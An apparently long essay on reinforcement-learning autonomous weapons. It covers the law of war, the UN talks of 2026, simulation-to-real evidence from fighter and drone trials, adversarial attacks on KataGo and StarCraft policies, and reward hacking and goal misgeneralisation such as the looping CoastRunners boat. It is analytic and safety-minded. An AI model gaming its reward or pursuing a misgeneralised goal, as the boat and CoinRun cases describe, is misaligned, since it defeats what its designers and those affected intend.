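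Under the proportionality rule (Articles 51 and 57), an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the attacker expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. For example, destroying one truck wouldn't justify killing a queue of people at the bakery beside it.

Precaution (Article 57) requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Attackers must do what is feasible to check the target, pick the weapon and the moment that will do the least harm to civilians, and call off the attack if they turn out to be wrong. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war-crimes tribunal called this duty "high but not absolute". Hua finds that the law never defines constant care, which is one reason lawyers can disagree about how much control over a weapon the duty requires.

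### Why foresight matters

The legal argument against unpredictable weapons goes like this:

1. The rules bind people. A drone can't break the law, but the commander who launches it can.
2. The rules require judgements about the future. To assess proportionality, a commander has to compare the harm and the advantage to be expected from the attack.
3. To form an expectation, the commander needs a fair idea of what the weapon will hit, where and when, and how often it will be wrong.
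4. An autonomous weapon selects its target after launch, so the commander has to know how it will respond to whatever it meets.
5. Nobody wrote down how a learned policy responds. Developers know this mainly from tests, and tests cover only a small part of what can happen in a war.
6. If the tests reveal little about the place where the commander wants to use the weapon, the expectation is a guess. A commander who launches on a guess hasn't applied the rules.

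Some invented numbers show how much uncertainty is too much. A commander sends twenty drones against a supply column. Each will attack one vehicle, and there is a chance q that it picks a civilian vehicle, which on average has two people in it. If every such attack kills both, then:

expected civilian deaths = 20 × q × 2 = 40q

With q at 1%, the figure is 0.4, and destroying most of the column may well justify the risk. With q at 30%, it is 12, and the attack is probably illegal. If the tests show only that q lies between 1% and 30%, the range is too wide for the commander to tell whether the attack is proportionate. A weapon with a known error rate of 30% would be easy to judge, and a responsible commander would not use it.

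Hua cites the military lawyer Alan Schuller, who argues that a commander needs to be able to predict a weapon's behaviour only where it matters to the law. In the ICRC's comparison with a drop of water on a mountain, the commander would need to know which lake the drop will reach, but not its route. Predictability alone doesn't make an attack lawful. The ten quadcopters that reportedly attacked near Bakhmut were instructed to destroy everything they encountered. That behaviour is easy to predict, but it would be lawful only if nobody but enemy fighters was there.

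Unpredictability also makes it harder to punish anyone afterwards. International criminal law generally holds fighters responsible for consequences they could reasonably foresee. Hua notes that if a learned policy fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, it may be impossible to show that anyone had the guilty mind that a conviction requires.

### What the critics would prohibit

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons and put binding limits on the rest. The first kind is weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, a problem the ICRC has long worried machine learning makes more likely. The second is weapons that target people. The remaining weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, in places without civilians, and for a limited time over a limited area. A person would have to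 supervise them and be able to switch them off.

In August 2026 the ICRC joined the United Nations in calling for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, 2026). On 24 November its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026). Human Rights Watch warns in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that civilians will be dangerously exposed to fast-moving military technology unless states act decisively.

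An older paper, Eckersley's *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018), gives the most direct warning about reinforcement learning. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, Eckersley advised armed forces to keep machine learning out of target selection, fire control and most command and intelligence work, and to use it for logistics, repairs and defensive cybersecurity. Some of his reasons apply to any recognition system. For example, researchers had put markings on a turtle that made image software mistake it for a rifle.

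Eckersley thought reinforcement learning had further problems. A policy may raise its score in ways nobody wanted, as when one steered a speedboat in loops to collect bonus points and never finished the race. It may also behave badly, perhaps catastrophically, under distribution shift, and researchers had only begun to work out how to test for this. He concluded that armed forces shouldn't deploy such systems "unless and until significant breakthroughs" make them robust and predictable.

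This is a conditional moratorium, and the condition is hard to apply because Eckersley didn't say what would count as a breakthrough. In 2018 reinforcement learning was only beginning to do well at complex strategy games, and by 2026 researchers were using policies to fly real quadcopters in indoor chases. But that is progress in skill, which Eckersley expected to stay ahead of reliability.

### Soldiers and shells are unpredictable too

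People who favour limits reply that the law has never demanded certainty. Unguided artillery shells scatter, often by a hundred metres or more at long range. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes, helped by a computerised air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Schuller calls for "reasonable predictability" because no one can achieve near-certainty. People who favour limits also argue that if a learned weapon hits civilians less often than people do, refusing to use it will lead to more civilian deaths.

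This is a serious reply, but shells and soldiers differ from learned policies. Gunners have measured for generations how shells scatter. Shells cluster around the aim point, and large misses are rarer than small ones, so a commander can draw a circle on the map and keep it away from a school. A target recogniser's mistakes don't cluster this way. They happen wherever a civilian coach looks like an army truck. Confining the drone to a set area partly solves this, but the drone could still attack a coach inside that area.

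Landmines are a closer match, since the person who lays a mine doesn't know who will set it off. But more than 150 states have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because a child can set one off as easily as a soldier can, so the comparison is awkward for defenders of autonomous weapons.

Soldiers usually understand what an order is for. A soldier ordered to destroy army trucks who finds that one is carrying the wounded will probably hold fire, even without having practised that exact case. A court can also question and punish a soldier.

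Soldiers also tend to make different mistakes, whereas every copy of a frozen policy has the same flaws. Suppose a thousand pilots each have an independent 1% chance of attacking the wrong vehicle. They will make about ten mistakes, and almost never more than twenty. Now suppose a thousand drones share a policy that works perfectly except in a certain kind of fog, which occurs on one day in a hundred. The average is still ten mistakes per thousand attacks, but on a foggy day all thousand drones attack the wrong vehicle. Eckersley similarly argues that an enemy who finds a way to hack one drone may be able to seize all of them.

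He also worries about machines that react to one another. In 2010 a single trader's orders helped set off a trillion-dollar stock market crash when trading algorithms responded to them. Markets can usually recover from such failures, but armies may not be able to undo the result if their automatic defences fire on each other by mistake.

The point about shared flaws is the best answer to the reply, because it holds even if the machine's average error rate is lower than a pilot's. But it isn't a conclusive argument for prohibition, because an army could limit how many weapons run the same policy at once, and when developers find a flaw, they can fix every copy with a single update.

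### Hua's case against more human control

Hua agrees that learning weapons are hard to predict and explain, but does not think this makes them illegal. Hua argues that because Article 57 exists to spare civilians, its duty of constant care may require leaving a person out when their involvement would make things worse for civilians.

Other lawyers stop short of this. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes want a human legal judgement before each attack. Peter Margulies would let a weapon act alone when it does the job at least as well as a person, provided it requests review in risky places such as cities and people can always override it. Hua would drop even the override in some cases. In Hua's example, a weapon plans to strike target X, which will kill ten civilians, and a supervisor switches to target Y because it looks more obviously lawful. Hua argues that Y may turn out worse. (In the printed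 text, Y kills fewer than ten, which must be a slip, since the supervisor would then have been right.) Automation bias is trusting a machine too much, and Hua uses "reverse automation bias" for distrusting a machine's good decision because it looks odd.

Hua would replace supervision with evidence that a learning weapon is at least reasonably predictable in obeying the law. Hua also wants programmers to make the weapon as likely to comply as is feasible, and developers to test it with many different operators, since people's reactions to the machine must be predictable too.

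The example works only because the reader already knows how many people each choice will kill, which a real supervisor doesn't know. To trust the weapon's choice of X, an army would need a track record showing that the weapon estimates civilian deaths better than officers do in similar conditions. People came to trust Go programs because they won games under fixed rules with a clear result. Wars rarely provide a similar test, since attackers often don't find out how many civilians they killed.

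Hua also assumes that all reinforcement learning continues during use, so the article describes these weapons as constantly changing. But developers can freeze a policy after training, which removes one source of unpredictability. A commander still can't foresee how the frozen policy will respond to an untested observation.

### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that already restricts incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025), without deciding what kind of instrument it would be.

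In March 2026 the experts worked through a draft text (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, warned in a Reuters interview carried by bdnews24 (2026) that technology would overtake the talks if governments waited. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN (2026) transcript.

In October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed treaty negotiations, with fifteen days of talks a year and a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that a group of seven countries had wanted twenty-five days and a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

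The CCW's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

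Instead, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of a text. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". Ziegler (2026) is less positive in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states hadn't agreed to immediately start negotiating a binding instrument.

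The talks focus on autonomy more than on how a weapon acquired its behaviour, although China's definition of the weapons it would ban does mention learning. They cover handwritten software that selects and attacks targets, but probably not a learned policy that only steers a weapon toward a target a person has picked.

### Where the two positions part

The table shows how the 2023 directive and the ICRC's proposals differ when applied to five versions of the armed camera drone.

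| Version of the drone | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC proposals |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picks the truck and a learned policy flies to it | Allows it as a semi-autonomous weapon | Don't apply, since a person selects the target |
| A frozen policy picks army trucks for twenty minutes over empty farmland | Allows it after tests and senior review | Would allow it under supervision |
| The same policy does this over a town for a week | Could allow it, if officials accept the test results | Would rule it out because of the place and the duration |
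| A frozen policy hunts soldiers on foot | Could allow it after tests and senior review | Would prohibit it |
| A policy keeps learning during missions | Could allow it, with new tests after changes | Would prohibit it if people can't predict its effects |

If reinforcement learning produced the policy, Eckersley's advice would exclude all five until the breakthroughs arrive, even the drone that an operator aims.

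The dispute over autonomous weapons that target soldiers has little to do with machine learning. The ICRC has ethical objections to letting sensors and software determine that a particular person dies, and better test results wouldn't resolve them.

The town and the policy that keeps learning are harder cases because the disagreement there is about evidence. The directive lets senior officials decide, weapon by weapon, whether the tests are good enough, while the ICRC wants states to agree on some of the answers beforehand. If tests predict behaviour in war well, states that follow the ICRC's approach would give up weapons that might have spared civilians. Otherwise, officials acting under the directive will approve weapons on evidence that is weaker than it looks, and in wartime they will be under pressure to do so.

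The two sides also disagree about who should be able to change the rules. A president can order a new directive in 90 days, which is a good argument for a treaty. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and they can leave. The Baltic states, Finland and Poland have withdrawn from the landmine ban since Russia invaded Ukraine.

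## Whether skill learned in simulation holds in real combat

Tests are an especially uncertain guide to how reinforcement learning systems will behave in war, because a policy usually does nearly all of its training in simulation. Most of the public evidence on whether its skill carries over to the real world comes from fighter aircraft. Since 2020, developers have moved from simulated dogfights to flying real jets against human pilots, though all of those pilots were on the developers' own side.

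### How an air-combat policy gets its practice

Real fighter jets don't fly often enough to train a policy by trial and error. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) notes that flight data is scarce, costly and often classified, so developers train policies in simulators. How much of a policy's skill carries over to a real jet depends on how accurately the simulator models the jet, its sensors and its weapons.

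The core of such a simulator is a flight dynamics model, a set of equations for how an aircraft responds to its controls. Many times a second, the policy receives numbers describing both aircraft and chooses positions for the stick, rudder and throttle. The simulator then uses the equations to calculate where the aircraft goes next. A computer can run this loop much faster than real time.

The policy also needs opponents to train against. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied opponents for a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The laboratory's simplest programs flew straight and level, and better ones followed a script. It trained the best ones by self-play, in which the newest version of the policy fought a collection of frozen older versions, meeting the stronger ones more often. Once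 the newest version won often enough, a copy of it joined the collection and training continued. Keeping old versions gives the policy more varied opponents, so it is less likely to learn tricks that work against only one of them.

To choose opponents, the laboratory used Elo ratings, which come from chess. In a common version of the system, the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

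expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

A policy rated 200 points above its opponent should score about 76%. But a single rating can't represent rock-paper-scissors results. If policy A beats B in 70% of fights, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%, all three will end up with the same rating, although each usually loses to one of the others.

The simulator will also be wrong about some things. Suppose it lets the aircraft turn at 20 degrees per second, but the real one, loaded with fuel, manages 18. A policy that has learned to turn for exactly ten seconds will come out 20 degrees short. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which developers vary the physics and add sensor noise from one practice fight to the next. The training goal becomes:

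maximise the average, over settings ξ, of the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here ξ is one set of simulator settings, such as a turn rate, a wind speed and a level of radar error. If the turn rate varies between 16 and 22 degrees per second, timing the turn no longer works well, and the policy does better by tracking where the nose is pointing. Some performance is lost, because a policy that has to work for many possible aircraft can't exploit the exact limits of any one of them. The method also covers only the kinds of error that developers think to vary.

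Teams in DARPA's fighter programme ran their software first in simulation, then with the aircraft's hardware connected to a simulator, and finally in flight on a real aircraft, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025). Search, a test pilot for remotely piloted aircraft, writes that this process could take years, although one team that included MIT researchers flew a new type of neural network within six months.

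### Five wins in a simulator

Eight teams competed in the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. A program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat one from the defence giant Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. It then faced a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and lost all five simulated duels, which began from neutral positions.

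*AI Versus Ace* reports that Heron trained its program by reinforcement learning and that the program had flown four billion dogfights, equivalent to about 12 years of combat experience. Those two numbers are inconsistent, since each dogfight would have lasted less than a tenth of a second.

The simulation gave the programs a lot of help. The Lockheed team's paper on its entry, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), reports that each program received its opponent's position, speed, attitude, turning rates and remaining health fifty times a second, with no sensor noise. In a real dogfight, a pilot has to estimate the opponent's movements by eye and with radar, and can lose sight of the other aircraft. DeMay and colleagues, who organised the contest, list "perfect state information" among its unrealistic features.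 They designed Banger's display to provide similar information, but a person still had to read it.

The weapon was simplified too. A program didn't fire bullets. It did damage whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet (150 to 900 metres) away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose:

damage per second = (3000 − distance in feet) / 2500

An aircraft did damage at a rate of 1 per second from 500 feet away and 0.4 per second from 2,000 feet away. It lost if its health reached zero or its altitude dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight with no winner after five minutes was a draw. These rules suited a program that could hold the aircraft's nose very steady. Many of Heron's kills came from head-on gun attacks, which raise questions about what the scoring rewarded.

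Five wins are also a small sample. A program that wins 55% of its fights will win five in a row about once in twenty attempts. A better reason to be careful is that Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0, in a separate match, although it had just lost four fights out of five to Heron. Two programs of very different strength got the same perfect score against a human, so the score is weak evidence of how good either was.

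Lockheed's entry also shows how much results depend on the opponent. It consisted of three policies with different fighting styles and a fourth that chose between them ten times a second. Pope and colleagues trained it by self-play and against thirty other opponents. They found that the best style depended on the starting position and the opponent, and that one style did better against aggressive opponents than against defensive ones. The finished program won between 62 and 65 of 100 practice fights against each of three opponents, but it did not keep that advantage against Heron.

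When the Lockheed team moved a trained policy to a different type of graphics processor, the same inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. Over a five-minute fight, in which the policy makes up to 15,000 decisions, these differences grew and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places. A real aircraft differs from its simulation by far more than one part in a million, but Pope and colleagues left imperfect information and varied physics for later work.

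The fifth duel is the most relevant to how a trained program would handle an enemy who adapts. The contest's rules didn't allow programs to learn during the tournament, so Heron's policy was frozen, but Banger could learn. Banger lost the first four duels quickly but survived the opening passes of the fifth by turning hard out of the plane of the fight. That duel lasted much longer, though Heron's program still won. It was the only duel in which either side adapted, and one changed tactic in five duels is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

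### From the simulator to an F-16

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force rebuilt so a computer can fly it. DARPA first gave AI software control of it in December 2022. Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets* quotes programme manager Ryan Hefron as saying there were no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Engineers then had to change the software quickly. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

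In September 2023, the AI-flown X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The tests began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were a little over a second from colliding. The pilots aboard the X-62A as a precaution never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. This is good evidence that software trained in a simulator can fly a fighter near its limits without endangering it, and testing this was the programme's main purpose.

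The DARPA dogfighting test is much weaker evidence about winning. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials said the AI "performed well in general" but withheld its win-loss record for national security reasons. A few weeks later, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reported that some versions were already beating human pilots. It gives no numbers, so readers can't tell whether those versions won most fights or a few.

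These accounts of the X-62A refer to machine learning, but none says that its dogfighting software used reinforcement learning. Copp describes software that trains on millions of data points in a simulator, flies, and then returns to the simulator with the flight data. The X-62A's test pilots told Copp that some lessons can only be learned in the air. The chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said "it's all guesswork" until you fly.

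Search explains that the X-62A's software also didn't have to find its opponent with sensors, because the other aircraft sent it the necessary data directly, in fewer than 100 numbers. An enemy wouldn't send this data, and real sensors can produce megabits per second that a computer has to turn into a usable picture first. A radar warning receiver may also report a threat that isn't there, and an infrared camera can lose an aircraft that doesn't stand out against the sky. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, the aircraft has to rely on its inertial system, whose position estimate can drift by 1.5 kilometres or more in an hour. The September 2023 flights didn't test whether the software could handle any of these problems.

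### Centaur over the Baltic

In 2025, the Swedish company Saab and the German company Helsing went a step further with Centaur, Helsing's AI agent for fighting beyond visual range, where pilots find each other by radar and fire missiles from tens of kilometres away. This kind of fight depends less on quick handling and more on choosing when to approach, fire and turn away. Helsing (2025) states that it trained Centaur by self-play reinforcement learning, so this is one of the few military aircraft programmes whose training method is clear.

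Centaur flew a Saab Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June, making three flights according to Saab. Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reports that the first two were "conducted via a simulator", which is hard to reconcile with Saab's account unless the aircraft was real and only the opponent was simulated. The third flight certainly had a real opponent, a Gripen D with a human crew.

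On that flight, according to Saab (2025), the team varied the starting distance, the speeds and the angles at which the aircraft met. In some runs it also cut off Centaur's data from command and control, which was a useful test of robustness because an enemy would try to cut the same link. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that an airborne early-warning aircraft supported both fighters and that the missiles were simulated. A pilot sat in the Gripen E throughout and could take back control.

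Unlike the X-62A's software, Centaur had to work with imperfect information, because it tracked its opponent with the Gripen's own sensors. But Saab and Helsing published no score. Helsing claims Centaur has "human-level capabilities", and Marcus Wandt, the Saab executive and test pilot who flew with it, said a human victory over an AI-supported opponent is "not a given", but both statements come only from the companies involved.

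The training figures also come from Helsing. GovConExec, citing the company's website, reports more than 500,000 simulated flight hours. Antoine Bordes, a Helsing vice president, told TWZ that Centaur collected about 50 pilot-years of experience in a few hours. The figures roughly agree if a pilot-year means a year of flying day and night, since 500,000 hours is about 57 such years. A human pilot who flies 200 hours a year would need 2,500 years to fly that much. However, Centaur flew all those hours against copies of itself in Helsing's simulator, without the real weather, broken radars and many other people that a human pilot with 2,000 hours has met.

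### Two more jets in 2026

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown a more ordinary F-16 than the X-62A. The aircraft belongs to the VENOM programme, which adds a kit to standard F-16s so that the pilot can use a switch to hand control to the AI and take it back. Engineers automated the sensors as well as the flight controls without changing the jet's core software. This should let the Air Force test AI on many aircraft with operational sensors, which would address one of Search's main complaints about the X-62A.

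In its announcement, DARPA doesn't say how developers trained the agent, whether it fought an opponent, or how well it performed. The VENOM flights are therefore mainly evidence that the Air Force now has a testbed for better experiments. The programme manager, James Valpiani, said "many hard questions remain" about whether combat AI will perform well and deserve trust in modern warfare. The next step is to fly several agents at once, beyond visual range.

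Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told journalists on 30 October that the company's own AI agents were ready for operational deployment after about two years of flight tests on the Gripen E, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). He said they were held up only by how fast Sweden's air force and its procurement agency could absorb them, which might take "months, or single digits of years". The tests included denying an area to an enemy and assessing damage after an attack.

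Saab is the only source for this claim of readiness. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) reports that an agent flew the Gripen by itself in combat scenarios beyond visual range, but does not identify an opponent or give a result. It is also unclear how Saab trained the agents that flew. Halldale refers to "various AI techniques", and AIN reports only that Saab's training centre can train reinforcement learning agents.

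AIN reports that Saab, using a very large computer, can now simulate a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time 1,200 simulations used to take. This should help a great deal with rare events. If a dangerous combination of speed and position occurs once in a million flights, 1,200 flights will almost certainly miss it, while a billion will produce about a thousand examples. But if the simulator makes the enemy's missile turn too slowly, all billion flights will contain that error, and the policy will learn to rely on it.

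### Drones that beat racing champions

Civilian drone racing provides better-documented evidence because the races are public and have winners. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported in 2023 that their small racing drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. Swift used an onboard camera and motion sensors, a network trained by supervised learning to recognise the corners of the gates, and a policy trained in simulation by reinforcement learning.

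To deal with simulator errors, the team flew the drone on the real track, recorded how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulation, built a model of the differences, and continued training with that model included. The X-62A's pilots described the same cycle. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former league champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi. It used one camera and a network, trained by reinforcement learning, that sent commands directly to the motors.

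These results settle part of the question by showing that flying skill learned in simulation can carry over to real machines. A policy trained in simulation can outfly the world's best human pilots on a real machine with its own sensors. The policies in the indoor interception experiment also worked on a real machine, on a smaller scale.

Racing is more forgiving than combat, though. Swift knew the track beforehand and trained on it. The gates didn't move, and nobody tried to hide them. The human pilots were trying to outrace Swift, not make it crash. Even in these conditions, Swift was somewhat fragile. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the other drone, four from hitting a gate, and two from being too slow. The human pilots could sometimes keep flying after a collision, but Swift had never trained for that.

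### An opponent who looks for weaknesses

The strongest evidence that superhuman skill can hide large gaps comes from the board game Go, where self-play has had its greatest success. In a two-player game with a winner and a loser, self-play is meant to find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, a policy learns to respond to what copies of itself do, so it may never learn to answer a plan that those copies never try.

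KataGo is a Go program far stronger than any human. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking program to beat it. They kept KataGo fixed while the attacker learned by playing against it repeatedly. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

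Amateurs could easily beat the attacker at Go, but it had learned to exploit KataGo's tendency to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. The attacker drew KataGo into building such a ring, surrounded it slowly, and captured the whole group, usually before KataGo reacted. Human players could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program without a computer's help during play.

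Developers then tried to fix the problem. In 2024, Tom Tseng, Pelrine, Gleave and others tested three defences by training new attackers against each:

| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Adding ring positions to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% |

The first two defences worked against the attacks they were trained on, but not against new ones. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, so the defences still had almost the same weakness they had been trained to fix. Go is also an easy case in some ways, since the rules never change, both sides see the whole board, and the defender can practise without limit.

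The same weakness has appeared outside Go, in simulated bodies that move under simulated physics. This matters because a sceptic could argue that an attacker in Go can place each stone exactly, while wind and sensor error would spoil a delicate trap in the air. In a paper published in 2020, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker to stop a simulated humanoid robot from running past it. The attacker learned to fall down and wave its limbs in odd positions without touching the runner, and the runner, trained by self-play against opponents that stood up, often fell over too. The runner did far better when the researchers hid the attacker's position from it.

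### False data for a simulated commander

An enemy can also corrupt the information a policy receives. In 2024, Ahaan Dabholkar and colleagues, from Purdue University and the US Army's research laboratory, tested this on policies trained to command military units on custom maps in the strategy game StarCraft II. They trained the policies with PPO and another standard reinforcement learning method, then let an adversary add noise to the battlefield information. The policies were highly vulnerable, and the researchers called for more robust training methods before anyone uses such systems in war.

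Some simplified arithmetic shows why chosen noise is so much worse than ordinary sensor noise. Suppose a policy decides between attacking and holding by adding up 200 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1:

score for attacking = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀₀x₂₀₀

An adversary who knows the weights can change each of the 200 inputs by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score. With weights of size 0.1, the score falls by 200 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.4. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the score by only about 0.03. A policy can therefore pass thousands of tests with random noise and still fail against noise chosen by an adversary. Domain randomisation, as developers normally use it, protects mainly against random noise.

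The experiment is limited evidence about real headquarters because StarCraft II is a game about space armies and the adversary could alter the policy's data directly. A real enemy would have to break into a data link, send false signals or put out decoys, which would give it much less precise control over the data. But armies already use decoys and false signals against human commanders.

### What a friendly opponent can't test

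Let W(π, μ) be the share of fights that a policy π wins against an opponent who uses tactics μ. A friendly trial measures this share for the tactics that the friendly pilots happen to use. An enemy who adapts is looking for the tactics that make it as small as possible, so what matters in a long war is:

the lowest value of W(π, μ) over all the tactics μ the enemy can manage

A policy's result in a friendly trial is an upper limit on how well it will do against a clever enemy, apart from luck in a small sample. Its result against that enemy can be much lower, as KataGo's was. More friendly fights make the upper limit more precise, but they don't raise the minimum that can be expected unless the pilots try hard to find a weakness and have time to do it.

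How close an enemy could get to the lowest value depends largely on its access to the policy. The Go researchers could play KataGo as often as they liked. An air force can't fight the enemy's jets a million times, and each failed experiment may kill a pilot. But if it captured a copy of the frozen policy, it could run the experiments in its own simulator. Fighters are seldom captured in good condition, but attack drones come down on enemy territory every day, sometimes with a readable computer, as the one that struck Zaporizhzhia did. The cheap weapons that armies want in the largest numbers are therefore probably the easiest to study and the most worthwhile to beat, since a trick that works on one copy works on all of them.

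Human pilots also have weaknesses that enemies look for. A fair test would compare the worst-case performance of a policy with that of a trained pilot, but nobody has published one. A pilot who survives an ambush can warn the squadron that evening, whereas a frozen policy will remain vulnerable to the same ambush until its developers find out what happened, retrain it, test it and send out an update. The weakness could lose a campaign if that takes six months, but it may not matter much if it takes two days.

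The published accounts of the fighter trials don't describe a test like the one the Go researchers ran. A developer could run one fairly cheaply, since the simulator already exists. The developer would freeze the policy it intends to field and give a copy to a separate team with a large computer. That team would train an attacking policy, rewarding it only for beating the frozen one. A human pilot could then try the best attacks against the real aircraft. A weakness that works only in the simulator matters little, but one that a pilot can reproduce in the air would be a good reason to delay fielding. If the team found nothing after a serious attempt, a commander would learn much more from that than from another 5–0 win against a friendly pilot.

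## Whether a reward can express what commanders and the law require

Even if a policy's skill holds up in combat, the policy will do only what its training rewarded. Soldiers can usually fill in what an order leaves unsaid, but developers have to put all of it into a reward formula that a computer can calculate at every step of a simulation. Training gives no weight to anything they leave out. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) note in *RL-STPA*, a hazard-analysis paper with co-authors from a US Army research command, that the reward implicitly defines all of a policy's objectives, including safety.

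A policy trained on a reward can fail to do what people want for two reasons. In reward misspecification, the reward scores the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is sound, but the policy learns a different goal that earned the same reward during training.

### A boat that never finished its race

The speedboat that Eckersley mentioned in his warning to armed forces is the standard example of reward misspecification. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a policy trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players assume that the aim is to finish quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for making progress. The policy learned to circle in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, timing each turn to hit them again. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the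 course, yet the policy scored on average 20% more than human players.

The learning method worked as intended, and more training would only have made the policy better at circling. The developers had used the game's score as the reward because it was available and usually correlates with winning.

Military developers have a similar reason to use stand-ins, because the result a commander cares about comes late and an untrained policy almost never achieves it. In a dogfight, a policy that flies at random may lose thousands of times without learning how to win. Developers often respond with reward shaping, which adds small rewards along the way, for example for getting behind the opponent. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping often encourages unintended behaviour and limits how good the policy can become, since the developer supplies part of the solution. Their alternative is curriculum learning,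 which starts with easy fights and gradually makes them harder. This reduces the need for stand-ins, but the final score still has to measure the right thing.

### A coin at the end of the level

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an experiment on goal misgeneralisation using CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the policy still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

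The reward was correct, since the policy received it only for getting the coin. But getting the coin and running to the far right had produced exactly the same reward in every training level, so training did not favor the first goal over the second. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

Something similar could happen with the armed camera drone. Suppose its simulator always shows army trucks in convoys and civilian vehicles on their own. The policy receives a reward only for attacking army trucks, but it may learn to attack any convoy. That policy would pass every test in the simulator, but in the field it would also attack a convoy of aid trucks.

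The boat earned an excellent score while behaving badly, so its training records would not have revealed the problem. The CoinRun policy lost reward as soon as the coin moved, so a tester can catch this kind of failure by varying the right feature. But the tester has to guess which feature matters, since convoys, colours, roads and the time of day could all have served as proxies for "army truck". Researchers don't yet have a reliable way to predict what a policy will learn. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and notes that qualitative arguments currently dominate the discussion.

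### The price of a wrong strike

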